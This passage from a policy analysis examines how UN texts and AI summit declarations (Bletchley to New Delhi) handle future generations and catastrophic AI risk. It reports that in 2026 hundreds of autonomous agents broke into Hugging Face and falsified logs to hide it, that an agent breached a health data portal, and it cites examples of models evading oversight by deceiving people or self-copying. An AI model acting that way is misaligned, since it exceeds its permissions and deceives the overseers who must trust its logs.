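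The philosopher Derek Parfit identified a difficulty with this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains that many present decisions affect who meets whom and when they conceive children, and therefore which people will exist. If a city builds a dirty power station, its residents in 2180 will be different people than if it hadn't. None of them can complain that the decision made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born. A defender of rights can reply that poisoned water violates a resident's right to health even if that resident would not otherwise have existed. This reply is fairly convincing for pollution, but it does not help with extinction.

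The equal footing that Deva wants creates a risk of misuse. Suppose a government detains a critic under an emergency law. If the text expresses only a duty to consider the future, the government has only a policy aim to set against the detainee's right. If future people have rights too, the government can claim to be defending the rights of billions who cannot contradict it. Deva would also include plants, animals and fungi among future generations, which would add more rights-holders for whom others must speak.

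Rights wording is safest where an independent court can hear both sides. A UN declaration has no such court, so a duty to carry out a specific task is the better choice there.

### The case against existential-risk thinking

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticise the concept of existential risk itself in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They agree that studying catastrophes is vital, but argue that the field's most influential framework, which they call the "techno-utopian approach", combines this study with longtermism, a utilitarian ethics and hopes of transforming humanity through technology. Defining existential risk as a loss of "potential" brings in this outlook, which most people do not share.

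The definition merges the question of what could kill everyone with the question of what kind of future would be good, and Cremer and Kemp would separate them. They also warn that security agencies could easily misuse the framework, and they want more democratic control over policies based on it.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who once supported longtermism, makes a harsher argument in *Against Longtermism* (2021). If the future could contain trillions of people, almost any harm to those alive today looks small beside a tiny reduction in the risk of losing that future. Torres fears that someone with power will take this reasoning seriously. Bostrom's work gives the fear some basis. Besides his argument about surveillance, he suggested in 2002 that states should be ready, as a last resort, to act pre-emptively against a country that endangered everyone.

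Both works are warnings based on what philosophers have written and how governments have behaved in other emergencies. Their evidence doesn't include a case in which a government acted on a theory of existential risk.

Longtermist authors reply that their view has limits. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), argues that concern for the long term does not justify violating people's rights. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), warns against fanaticism and unilateral action. He also counts an inescapable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, so a regime that permanently abolished freedom to prevent extinction would cause one. Bostrom himself discusses the danger that mass surveillance would entrench despots.

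These replies answer the charge of favouring atrocities, but they don't protect a UN text from misuse. A minister can quote one sentence about survival from the text without accepting a philosopher's chapter on moral limits, so drafters who want those limits to apply have to put them in the document itself.

The arithmetic problem also arises outside longtermism. Under Principle 6(e) of the Maastricht Principles, giving future lives less value than present ones is discrimination. Basson and colleagues quote the Secretary-General's remark that future generations will be "vastly more numerous". Together, these two statements would let the interests of future people outweigh those of present people on every question. The limit in Principle 7 prevents this, and a state that copied Principle 6(e) without it would have adopted the argument that Torres fears.

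### Testing the safeguards

The Declaration defines future generations as those that "do not yet exist", which guards against anti-abortion uses of the term better than it may appear to. A fetus already exists, so anyone who considers it a person has to count it among present generations, and the definition excludes it. Someone who believes it is not yet a person could count the later child as part of a future generation, but people with that belief seldom want to ban abortion. The definition's weak point is the word "generations", because a child due next month may belong to a generation whose other members are already at school.

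The definition also covers only those who *will* inherit the planet, so it gives nobody a claim to be brought into existence. This protects against pro-birth policy. The definition does not address emergency powers or neglect of the poor.

Referring to "present and future generations" reminds governments that the living count too, but it gives no rule for resolving conflicts between the two groups. The UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination says there is "no trade-off" between their needs, which is often true of schools and vaccines but cannot be true of every budget. The pairing also slightly weakens the definition. Because it places everyone in one group or the other, a campaigner who cannot get a fetus counted as part of future generations can argue that it belongs to present ones.

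The Declaration's burden clause provides that the poorest should not bear disproportionate costs. Critics can quote it if a government raises the price of cooking fuel to protect the climate and compensates nobody. But the clause does not define "disproportionate", and a minister who moves money from a food programme to underground shelters may argue that a cancelled benefit is not a cost. The clause also does not protect political prisoners or people who are neither rich nor among the poorest.

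The population clause lists demographic trends without calling any of them good or bad, so a government cannot quote the Declaration as a call for more or fewer births. But the clause does not limit the means a government may use to raise or lower births, and the Chinese and Romanian governments could both have accepted such a list.

States have already agreed on language that would help. In the programme they adopted at the 1994 population conference in Cairo, they recognised the right of "all couples and individuals" to decide freely and responsibly the number and spacing of their children. But the Holy See stated for the record at the time that it understood the phrase to mean married couples, so even this wording would reopen the bargaining over families.

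Explicit safeguard clauses are the most reliable protection because they name the misuse. For example, Principle 15 of the Maastricht Principles gives states no authority to break the UN Charter for the sake of future people, which rules out a war of aggression fought in their name. General clauses are easier to negotiate but weaker. The Pact's statement that its commitments are consistent with international law would not stop a government from claiming a permanent emergency, because international law allows emergencies. Specific clauses are harder for states to accept. Experts could agree on Principle 4(c), but states could not even agree to mention reproductive health in the Declaration.

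Finally, a text can limit who may speak for future people. Under Principle 22, states must give future generations meaningful representation through bodies such as ombudspersons, trustees or reserved seats in parliament, and must guarantee their independence. The principle does not specify who appoints the members or what a trustee may not do. A government could fill an independent-looking council with allies, and an anti-abortion group could apply for a seat.

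A tighter rule would let representatives of future generations demand information, publish objections and ask for a review, but not veto a law or restrict anyone's rights. A badly chosen representative could then do little harm beyond publishing a bad report. The rule would also limit what a good representative could do about a dangerous laboratory, and some advocates will think that too great a loss.

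### Redrafting a clause against its worst reading

Take a clause that a well-meaning delegation might propose:

*We will take all necessary measures to ensure the perpetuation of humankind for the benefit of future generations.*

A government could misuse a clause calling for "all necessary measures" to ensure the "perpetuation of humankind", even though the clause sounds respectable and the second phrase comes from UNESCO's 1997 declaration. For example, a government facing falling birth rates and an election it expects to lose could cite the clause to ban contraception, then postpone the election on the grounds that the ban is necessary and voters might reverse it. It could also cut food aid to pay for baby bonuses, since the clause mentions only future generations. "All necessary measures" is a particularly bad phrase here because the UN Security Council uses it to authorise military force.

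The first redraft replaces both dangerous phrases and adds the living:

*We will reduce risks of human extinction, for the benefit of present and future generations.*

This version is shorter, but a minister could still use it to justify a ban on contraception by quoting Elon Musk, who has called population collapse from low birth rates a bigger risk to civilisation than global warming. The drafters could add the Cairo wording, or they could avoid the subject of reproduction by listing the hazards as "from weapons, disease, artificial intelligence and natural disasters", which leaves out low birth rates. However, a closed list will miss dangers that nobody has thought of yet, which is a drawback in a sentence about extinction.

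The postponed election remains. An obvious addition is "Any restriction of rights for this purpose must comply with international human rights law". But a hostile reader would take "any restriction for this purpose" as permission to impose some. It is better to deny that the paragraph gives any new authority, and the same sentence can protect food aid:

*We will reduce risks of human extinction from weapons, disease, artificial intelligence and natural disasters, for the benefit of present and future generations. This paragraph authorises no new restriction of rights and no delay in helping people in poverty.*

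The government can still do all three things, but it can no longer cite this paragraph to justify them. It also keeps any emergency powers it has under existing law, such as quarantine during an outbreak, so health ministries should find the last sentence easier to accept.

| Draft | Words | Hostile readings still open | Likely objectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | Forced births, emergency rule, cuts to aid | Few, because each government can read it as it likes |
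| Extinction named, living people added | 15 | The same three, with less support in the text | Delegations that find "extinction" alarmist |
| Hazards listed | 23 | Emergency rule, cuts to aid | Nuclear-armed states over "weapons", island states over the absence of climate change |
| No new authority | 39 | None of the three | Donors who see a promise of money, and governments that want a freer hand in a crisis |

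The final version is a little more than twice as long as the original, and every addition gives another group of delegations a reason to object. Drafters could save words by moving the last sentence to the end of the document and applying it to every paragraph, but people could then quote the commitment without its limits, and opponents could remove those limits throughout by deleting one sentence. If the sponsors can keep only one improvement, they should keep the 15-word version. It adds no length, and it removes "all necessary measures" and "perpetuation", the two phrases that gave the hostile reading most of its support.

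## Catastrophic AI risk in summit declarations and UN texts

Since 2023, governments have met at a series of summits on artificial intelligence, each with a different host and title. According to Time, the summits began as a place to coordinate action against threats from advanced AI. The host government leads the drafting of a declaration, and the others decide whether to sign. The first declaration, from November 2023, contains the word "catastrophic", but the fourth, from February 2026, contains neither that word nor "risk".

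### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) recognised the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It said the harm could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that an AI system might do things its makers did not want. The declaration contains neither "existential" nor "extinction", although people often describe Bletchley as the summit on existential risk. The participants also made only a mild commitment to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks, which lets each government decide what is appropriate.

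South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces its texts. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed a declaration that does not mention severe or catastrophic harm. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement about "severe risks". As examples, they said a model might help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, or might "evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

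Although "severe" sounds weaker than "catastrophic", the ministers' statement was stronger on most other points. An advocate who tracked only the label would have missed this and recorded a loss. The statement described the hazards concretely enough for an engineer to test for them. The ministers also planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, and aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

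The statement from the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, which France and India co-chaired, contains no such proposals. The signatories commended the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the only specific danger they promised to keep addressing is the risk to "information integrity". It does not mention severe harm, weapons or loss of control.

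Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft dated 30 January that already omitted these subjects, so the omissions were not a last-minute concession. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), circulated on 7 February, differs from the adopted text in one sentence, about existing work on AI governance. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*.

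Britain and the United States refused to sign the statement. A British spokesperson told the BBC that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address harder questions about national security. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests that the refusal could mean Britain was willing to defend what it had started at Bletchley. That reading is generous, given that LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) reports that Downing Street also complained about how the statement handled opportunity. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the BBC that it was hard to identify what the government disagreed with.

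The United States gave no formal reasons, according to the Law Gazette, but Vice President JD Vance warned in his summit speech against an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". Before the summit, Transformer had suggested that the draft's emphasis on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability might put off the new administration. If that was the reason, this was politicisation, because the administration was objecting to vocabulary from American domestic politics and not to anything about dangerous models.

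India then hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsements of the summit's declaration, from 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The United States, Britain, China and Russia all endorsed it.

The declaration does not contain the words "catastrophic", "severe", "harm", "risk" or "safety". The closest it comes to the subject is the clause "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The word "voluntary" appears ten times. A search for "future generations" would find the preamble's mention of the AI-enabled world "that future generations will inherit", but that sentence imposes no obligations.

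| Text | Words on severe harm | Who joined | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Russia |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | None | 10 countries and the EU | China, India |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | "severe risks", with examples | 27 countries and the EU | China, Brazil |
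| Paris Statement, 2025 | None | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | None | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency | Nigeria and Türkiye, which had both joined at Bletchley |

A country missing from a declaration's list of signatories did not necessarily refuse to sign. Only Britain and the United States are known to have turned down an otherwise widely accepted text, which they did in Paris.

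*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counts 15 references to AI safety at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi. The Paris figure apparently includes every use of "safe" and "safety", since the phrase "AI safety" occurs only twice in that text, once in the name of the Bletchley summit. The Paris text contained none of the earlier wording on severe harm, so the count makes the change look more gradual than it was.

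### What the UN texts cover

The summit declarations apply only to the governments that sign them. All 193 UN members have negotiated texts on AI, so advocates can cite these more widely.

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI by consensus in March 2024, after negotiations led by the United States. States called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems and described the dangers mainly as threats to development, human rights and reliable information. The resolution covers only systems "in the non-military domain". Two months later, the leaders in Seoul credited it with establishing a global understanding that AI needs safeguards.

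The Global Digital Compact followed in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future. Near the start, states recognise that new technologies create "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known". This is broader than anything in the March resolution, and an advocate could reasonably quote it to support preparing for unfamiliar dangers. It is still weaker than the Pact's phrase "catastrophic and existential risks", which the negotiators did not repeat in the Compact's section on AI. In that section, states agreed to create an independent scientific panel and start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

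In August 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution setting out how the panel and the Dialogue would work. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report that must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The Dialogue brings governments and other groups together once a year, first in Geneva in July 2026 and then in New York in 2027. Both mandates exclude military uses of AI.

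The resolution provided for a co-chairs' summary of the Geneva meeting, not a negotiated declaration. Such a summary can put wording into circulation, as the chairs' summaries of the humanitarian conferences on nuclear weapons did, but it is not agreed language. Intergovernmental talks on "common understandings" begin only at the second meeting and feed into a review of the Compact in 2027. An advocate with a phrase to propose should therefore use the 2026 summary to look for allies and try to get the phrase into the text during the 2027 talks.

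The summits similarly exclude military uses of AI from their scope. Before the Paris summit, governments circulated a version of its statement with a note restricting it to civil uses, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", although the Bletchley and Seoul texts contain no such restriction.

Excluding military use removes a large part of the subject. In *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues at the Geneva Graduate Institute, the experts surveyed ranked military use as the most severe AI risk. States discuss it separately. For example, the proposal to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons went to disarmament forums. This separation probably makes the civil texts easier for military powers to accept, but it works badly for general-purpose models, because the same model can help a hospital schedule operations and an army choose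 targets.

### Dilution or a fair widening

Many people who work on AI safety think that between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, governments that wanted investment diluted the language on catastrophic risk. Others think a conversation among rich countries finally opened to everyone else. The record partly supports both views.

The argument for a fair widening starts with the low African participation at Bletchley, where only three African countries joined, compared with the twelve that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The United Nations reported that Secretary-General António Guterres said in a speech in Paris that AI's power "sits in the hands of a few" and warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". A government with few computers capable of running advanced models may worry more about being unable to use AI than about losing control of it.

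Singh and colleagues argue that development and access are legitimate organising principles for cooperation and should not have to wait until safety questions are settled. A commentary published by eTrade for all calls the shift in Paris from speculative dangers to immediate ones "a leap forward". India also opened its summit to the public, whereas Bletchley had been a closed event, and Brookings puts attendance in India at 300,000.

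The experts Ebner and colleagues consulted rarely described catastrophic AI risk in isolation, and usually linked it to weak and slow government. On that view, helping a health ministry hire people who understand AI would help address catastrophic risk, even if a policy text calling for it never mentions that risk.

But national and commercial interests also played a part, and the evidence for this is fairly direct. Seven months before the Paris summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) wrote that France's vision appeared designed partly to oppose the American and British focus on security. It added that France had almost sunk the EU's AI Act while trying to weaken new restrictions on powerful systems. Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit's preparations, dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes leaders who preferred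 to talk about accelerating AI, while people worried about loss of control met at side events.

In New Delhi, companies announced more than $200 billion of investment, according to Singh and colleagues. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, saw the US signature as evidence that the declaration was "AI-industry approved", according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*.

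The Seoul Ministerial Statement helps distinguish between the two explanations. It has paragraphs on severe risks as well as full sections on innovation and inclusivity, which cover poorer countries' access to AI, training and linguistic diversity. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all joined it. Adding developing countries' concerns therefore did not require deleting the reference to the risk of AI evading human control. Even the Bletchley Declaration had a passage on the digital divide and helping developing countries build capacity.

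The New Delhi text is also hard to explain as a broadening of scope, because it lost much of the language of inclusion too. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) points out that "inclusivity", a main theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech, does not appear in the declaration. Neither do "inclusive", "human rights" or "sustainable". One of India's working groups covered inclusion, but the corresponding part of the declaration is titled "Access for Social Empowerment".

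India had also wanted to keep the word "safety" in at least one place. Its working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared collection of tools for testing AI systems, for use in developing countries. During the negotiations this became the Trusted AI Commons, and the declaration's section on the subject is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a draft dated 10 February that already includes both changes and differs from the adopted text only in small corrections.

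DGA Group, a consultancy, attributes such changes to "external pressure" but does not identify its source. The United States is an obvious candidate. It had refused a text full of this vocabulary a year earlier, and its delegation told the summit that it opposed any international mandate to govern AI. It had also removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute in June 2025. Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. None of this shows who asked for which edit.

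The widening therefore explains most of what the hosts added, but much less of what disappeared. The causes probably differed between the two summits. In Paris, the French organisers' own scepticism is enough to explain the loss, because the wording on severe harm was already missing from a draft written ten days after the new American administration took office. In New Delhi, the wording was more likely dropped to secure a nearly universal list of signatures.

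France left catastrophic risk out of its declaration, but Britain and the United States still did not endorse it. India also used weaker wording and won the endorsement of both, along with China and Russia. In the terms used earlier to compare forums, India raised the chance of agreement (*p*) close to 1, but the share of the effect that remained (*k*) was close to zero for an advocate concerned with catastrophic risk.

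### A report that governments do not approve

The Bletchley summit also launched a scientific report, now called the International AI Safety Report. A British minister told Parliament that it would bring together the latest research on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

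Governments nominate experts to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts, but the scientists who write the report decide what goes into it. Unlike at the IPCC, government delegations do not approve the summary line by line, so a government cannot remove loss of control from the report by objecting to a sentence, or trade that sentence for something in another paragraph. Loss of control stayed in the report while it disappeared from the summit declarations.

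The report's disadvantage is that no government has accepted any sentence in it. Even a state that nominated an adviser to Bengio's panel can say that the scientists spoke for themselves. The report also makes no policy recommendations, so an advocate can use it to support a claim about danger but cannot copy a commitment from it.

Governments can easily ignore the International AI Safety Report, as the summits show. In Seoul, the leaders intended to use assessments such as this report "to guide and align our respective policies", and the ministers looked forward to the final version. The full report appeared less than two weeks before the Paris summit, but, as Knott points out in *Paris AI Summit summary*, the Paris statement doesn't mention it. The New Delhi Declaration doesn't mention it either.

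A modest remedy would be one sentence in the next declaration in which governments "welcome" the report and restate one of its findings in their own words. They would then have accepted that finding without being able to edit the rest of the report. But a delegation may agree only to "take note" of the report, which would leave its standing about the same.

### "Super intelligence" or "AI"

On 25 September 2026, after President Trump received President Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The dialogue was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two governments would also set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

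According to the American account, reported in InfoCom's Greek article *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), both leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence", or "SI", for the technologies concerned. But China called the same arrangement the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement of 26 September. Two days later, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. He added that China wanted the UN to have a central role in governing AI.

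Each government could keep its own term because each published its own account. A single negotiated text would have forced them to choose one term or put both in brackets.

The White House seems to use "superintelligence" simply as a new name for AI, which InfoCom links to Trump's personal preference. Researchers normally use the word for AI that is far more capable than people at almost everything, so advocates worried about extinction might be wrongly encouraged by seeing it in a US-China announcement. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the US government broadcaster VOA, explains that super intelligence is "commonly referred to as artificial intelligence" and calls Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, an "SI platform".

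If "super intelligence" covers every chatbot, the term no longer identifies the systems that people feared. This dilution is unusual because the term sounds stronger than the one it replaced but is less specific. An advocate who cites the American name for the dialogue as evidence that China recognises a special risk from superintelligent systems will be easy to contradict.

The possible agenda is more encouraging than the argument about the name. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said future talks could cover uncontrollable autonomous agents and non-state actors acquiring cyber and biological weapons capabilities, Yeni Şafak reported. Apart from the cyber element, these topics are close to the "severe risks" that ministers described in Seoul, in a statement China did not join. So far, though, this agenda is one official's description of what the two sides might discuss.

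In November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the dialogue had been established. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report dated 11 November from the Russian state agency Sputnik, says he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He said they were still establishing the incident channel, and he did not announce an agreed text.

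### The incidents of 2026

AI systems caused several incidents in 2026. According to VOA, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

These incidents came too late for the New Delhi Declaration, and Switzerland does not host the next summit until 2027, so the clearest place to look for their influence is the US–China announcement. It came about two months after the Hugging Face attack, and Bessent referred to uncontrollable agents, both of which are consistent with such influence. Paul Triolo of DGA Group told VOA that one likely reason to use the channel would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country, as had just happened.

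The word "incident" was not new to these texts, however. In Seoul in 2024, the leaders had listed monitoring "AI harms and safety incidents" among possible joint work. A channel needs a definition of the term, but the White House announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. The experts VOA interviewed had different cases in mind. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in might not have met that standard.

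Triolo also said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. The asteroid warning network already has such a threshold. For AI, ministers had hoped to have proposals on thresholds by February 2025.

The incidents may have made an emergency channel easier to agree on, but there is no sign yet that they helped restore any wording on catastrophic harm. A delegation that wants that wording back at the 2027 summit should start from paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4 of the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which describe the two severe risks. Switzerland, the summit's host, joined that statement, as did India, Britain and the United States. Persuading China will take a different argument, and Bessent's proposed agenda may provide one if Beijing confirms it.

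## Keeping the meaning after adoption

An adopted phrase gains force only when a paid official has the job of promoting it, a court relies on the idea, later texts repeat it, or a parliament writes it into law. It loses force when nobody uses it, or when people use it so loosely that it no longer means what states agreed. In the two years after states adopted the Declaration on Future Generations, the proposal that needed money stalled. The idea of fairness to later generations did better in the courts, although the judges relied on older texts.

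### The envoy

States had only taken note of the Secretary-General's proposal for a Special Envoy for Future Generations, but he decided to go ahead. Guy Ryder, the Under-Secretary-General for Policy, announced the plan at a conference in Hamburg on 7 October 2024. UNU, the UN's university, reported that the appointment would come "in the coming weeks". A month later, the Stimson Center's *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024) cited the announcement as evidence that the UN was "moving fast".

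Tilbury (2026) reports in *Future Generations in Global Governance* that the member states' budget committee declined to fund the post in June 2025 and that the proposed 2026 budget left it out. According to *Paragraph 32(a)*, a page of the United Nations' online tracker, officials finished the terms of reference and a budget proposal, but the appointment is "temporarily on hold" because of the UN's finances and its reforms. These include UN80, the cost-cutting and reform programme that António Guterres launched in 2025. In March 2026 the Assembly adopted a resolution on how it creates and reviews mandates, but this did not lift the hold. Tilbury found the post still vacant in August 2026, and there was no news of an appointment by December.

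The weak verb probably made the refusal easier. If states had requested an envoy, the committee would have been denying money for something the Assembly had asked for. Instead, it could turn down the Secretary-General's idea without contradicting anyone. But the UN was so short of money that a request might have failed too.

In *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, the School of International Futures, which campaigns for the envoy post, suggests funding it with philanthropic money. This would bypass the committee but make the envoy dependent on donors, who can change their priorities. Delegations that already think Northern organisations have too much influence would have a new reason to complain. Supporters of the idea should at least look for donors in several regions and publish what each one gives.

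Cheaper arrangements have advanced further. Tilbury reports that the Secretary-General's office is to set up a network of "focal points", officials in each UN body who are responsible for future generations, and planned their first meeting for early 2026. Jamaica and the Netherlands, which led the negotiation of the Declaration, have formed a Group of Friends of Future Generations with other member states. Neither arrangement needs a new salary, so both should survive budget cuts better than an envoy. But officials who take on this role alongside a full-time job may not do much for future generations.

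Tilbury contrasts the UN's delay with the European Commission, which adopted a Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness on 4 March 2026 and presented it as a contribution to the Pact. The Commission already has a commissioner for the subject and will publish a progress report in early 2028. The Commission has indeed moved faster, but much of its strategy is about housing, stable jobs, health care and inheritance, and it includes a "Youth Check" on how major proposals affect young people. Most of the people who would benefit soonest are already alive, so the Declaration's definition of future generations excludes them. The Commission's promises to use foresight and impact assessments could help people born later, if officials look far enough ahead.

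National governments would have to carry out most of the Declaration's promises. Wales, Hungary and Finland had set up institutions to speak for future generations before 2024, so those institutions did not result from the Declaration. The campaigners' first recommendation in SOIF's *Why an UN Envoy for Future Generations Cannot Wait* is to make sure that the Declaration's commitments reach domestic ministries, which suggests that many ministries don't yet know about them.

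### What the courts said

In March 2023 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires states to do about climate change. Vanuatu led the effort, and the Assembly adopted the request unanimously, according to UNU (2026). The question covered protecting the climate "for present and future generations". Fry, Tuvalu's climate ambassador, argues that the request's broad wording allowed the Court to consider intergenerational equity, or fairness between generations.

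The International Court of Justice gave its advisory opinion in July 2025. On future generations, it reached four conclusions:

1. Intergenerational equity is relevant to states' climate obligations. The 1992 climate convention and the preamble of the 2015 Paris Agreement both support this, and the Court itself had mentioned "generations unborn" in a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons.
2. It is a guide to interpreting the law. It must operate "without displacing or exceeding the limits of the applicable law", so it creates no new duty.
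3. States have to take the interests of future generations and the long-term effects of their conduct into account when they carry out the duties they already have.
4. Whether an individual can bring a claim against a state depends on the particular treaty. The Assembly had asked about individuals of "present and future generations", but the general rules on state responsibility give neither group a right to sue.

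The third conclusion is the most useful to an advocate. States already have a duty to take reasonable care to prevent significant harm to the climate, and the Court called the standard of care "stringent". A government that approved a coal plant after studying only the next twenty years of damage would now find it harder to argue that it had taken enough care. But the principle applies only where a duty already exists, so it would not by itself require a government to regulate a laboratory that makes dangerous pathogens.

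Advisory opinions are not binding, though governments and judges take them seriously. Supporters can also overstate this opinion. UNU's paper has a heading on how it "Advances the Rights of Future Generations", but the Court wrote of future generations' interests in its passage on intergenerational equity.

The opinion also indicates how a declaration can acquire legal weight. The Court recalled its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua v. United States, where it had treated states' adoption of a 1970 General Assembly declaration as an indication of what they believed the law to be. Such beliefs, together with what states do, make customary law. The Declaration on Future Generations could one day serve as similar evidence, but the Court did not cite it in its passage on intergenerational equity, and Britain's statement that the Declaration cannot impose obligations would count against using it.

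The Court's treatment of another principle, that the polluter should pay, suggests that the kind of document matters. This principle is in the 1992 Rio Declaration but not in the climate treaties, which is partly why the Court left it out of the applicable law. The Court accepted intergenerational equity, which the treaties do support. A few words in a treaty's preamble may therefore carry more weight in court than a whole principle in a declaration. This qualifies the usual advice that preamble wording has little effect, because a treaty's preamble comes with duties that judges have to interpret.

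The Inter-American Court of Human Rights used stronger language in *The Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025), dated 29 May and published on 3 July. The Court was responding to Chile and Colombia, which had asked in January 2023 what the American Convention on Human Rights requires in the climate emergency, as Verfassungsblog explains. It recognised a right to a healthy climate. According to I-CONnect's *When Climate Reached the Inter-American Court of Human Rights*, this is every person's right to live in a climate system free from dangerous human interference, and it protects both present and future generations.

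I-CONnect treats the new right as separate from the right to a healthy environment, while IGSD (2025), an environmental law institute, describes it as part of that right. Either way, the opinion is closer than the Declaration to the rights language that states removed in 2024. But the new right belongs to every person and also protects later generations, which is not quite the same as people who don't exist yet holding the right themselves.

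AIDA's *Opinión Consultiva 32* describes the opinion as having "authoritative interpretive value" for all members of the Organization of American States. AIDA is an environmental law group that campaigns on these issues, so a sceptical government would probably describe the opinion's authority less strongly. Advocates can use the opinion most easily before courts in countries that have joined the American Convention, but they cannot present it to the General Assembly as language that all states have accepted.

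National constitutions can have more direct effects. Since 1994, Germany's constitution has required the state to protect the natural foundations of life, with responsibility towards future generations. In the 2021 *Neubauer* case, the Constitutional Court relied partly on this clause when it found the country's climate law inadequate because it left too much of the work of cutting emissions until after 2030. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Advisory Opinion AO-32/25 on the Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025) describes the reasoning as "intergenerational proportionality". The complainants who won were young people, and the court upheld their freedom, not a claim by people yet to be born.

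### Existential risk in the UN's working documents

Officials rely on definitions, lists and surveys when they decide what to prepare for, so a term that appears only in a summit text may never affect their work. The Pact left "catastrophic and existential risks" undefined, as did two later UN publications that could have defined the term.

The first is the United Nations' *UN Global Risk Report* (2024), which the Secretary-General's office based on a survey carried out between February and May 2024. It acknowledges that the UN has no definition of global risk and, for its own purposes, defines one as an event or condition with "a significant negative impact on a large portion of humanity and the planet". It uses "catastrophic" only as an ordinary adjective and never uses "existential", even though Clarissa Rios Rojas, who had spoken to the UN about human extinction in 2021, was one of the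 outside reviewers and the Simon Institute took part in the consultations.

The survey could hardly have identified existential risks. Respondents rated 28 risks from 1 to 7 on how likely each was to do great harm by 2050 and on how severe the harm would be. The report combines the two ratings into an importance score. The analysts must have multiplied them, because the scores run from 23.4 to 37.2 and a sum could not exceed 14. A risk rated 2 for likelihood and 7 for severity would therefore score 14, while one rated 6 for both would score 36. The severity scale also stops at "extremely severe impact", so a respondent would have to give a 7 to both a terrible famine and the end of humanity.

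Weapons of mass destruction ranked 16th and AI 17th. The report defines the AI risk as adverse effects such as inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation. Its examples do not include people losing control of an AI system. The category "space-based event", which included an asteroid strike, ranked last.

An opinion article, Pearls and Irritations' *Humanity is 'risking catastrophe'* (2025), says that the UN's top risks include neither climate change nor weapons of mass destruction. This is only half right, because respondents ranked inaction on climate change first for importance. It is missing from the report's shorter list of "global vulnerabilities" because respondents thought international institutions were better prepared for it than for any other risk. The article's objection to ranking threats by opinion is stronger. Only 83 of the 1,111 responses came from representatives of member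 states, and 46% came from Europe and North America, so the ranking is not a position that governments have taken.

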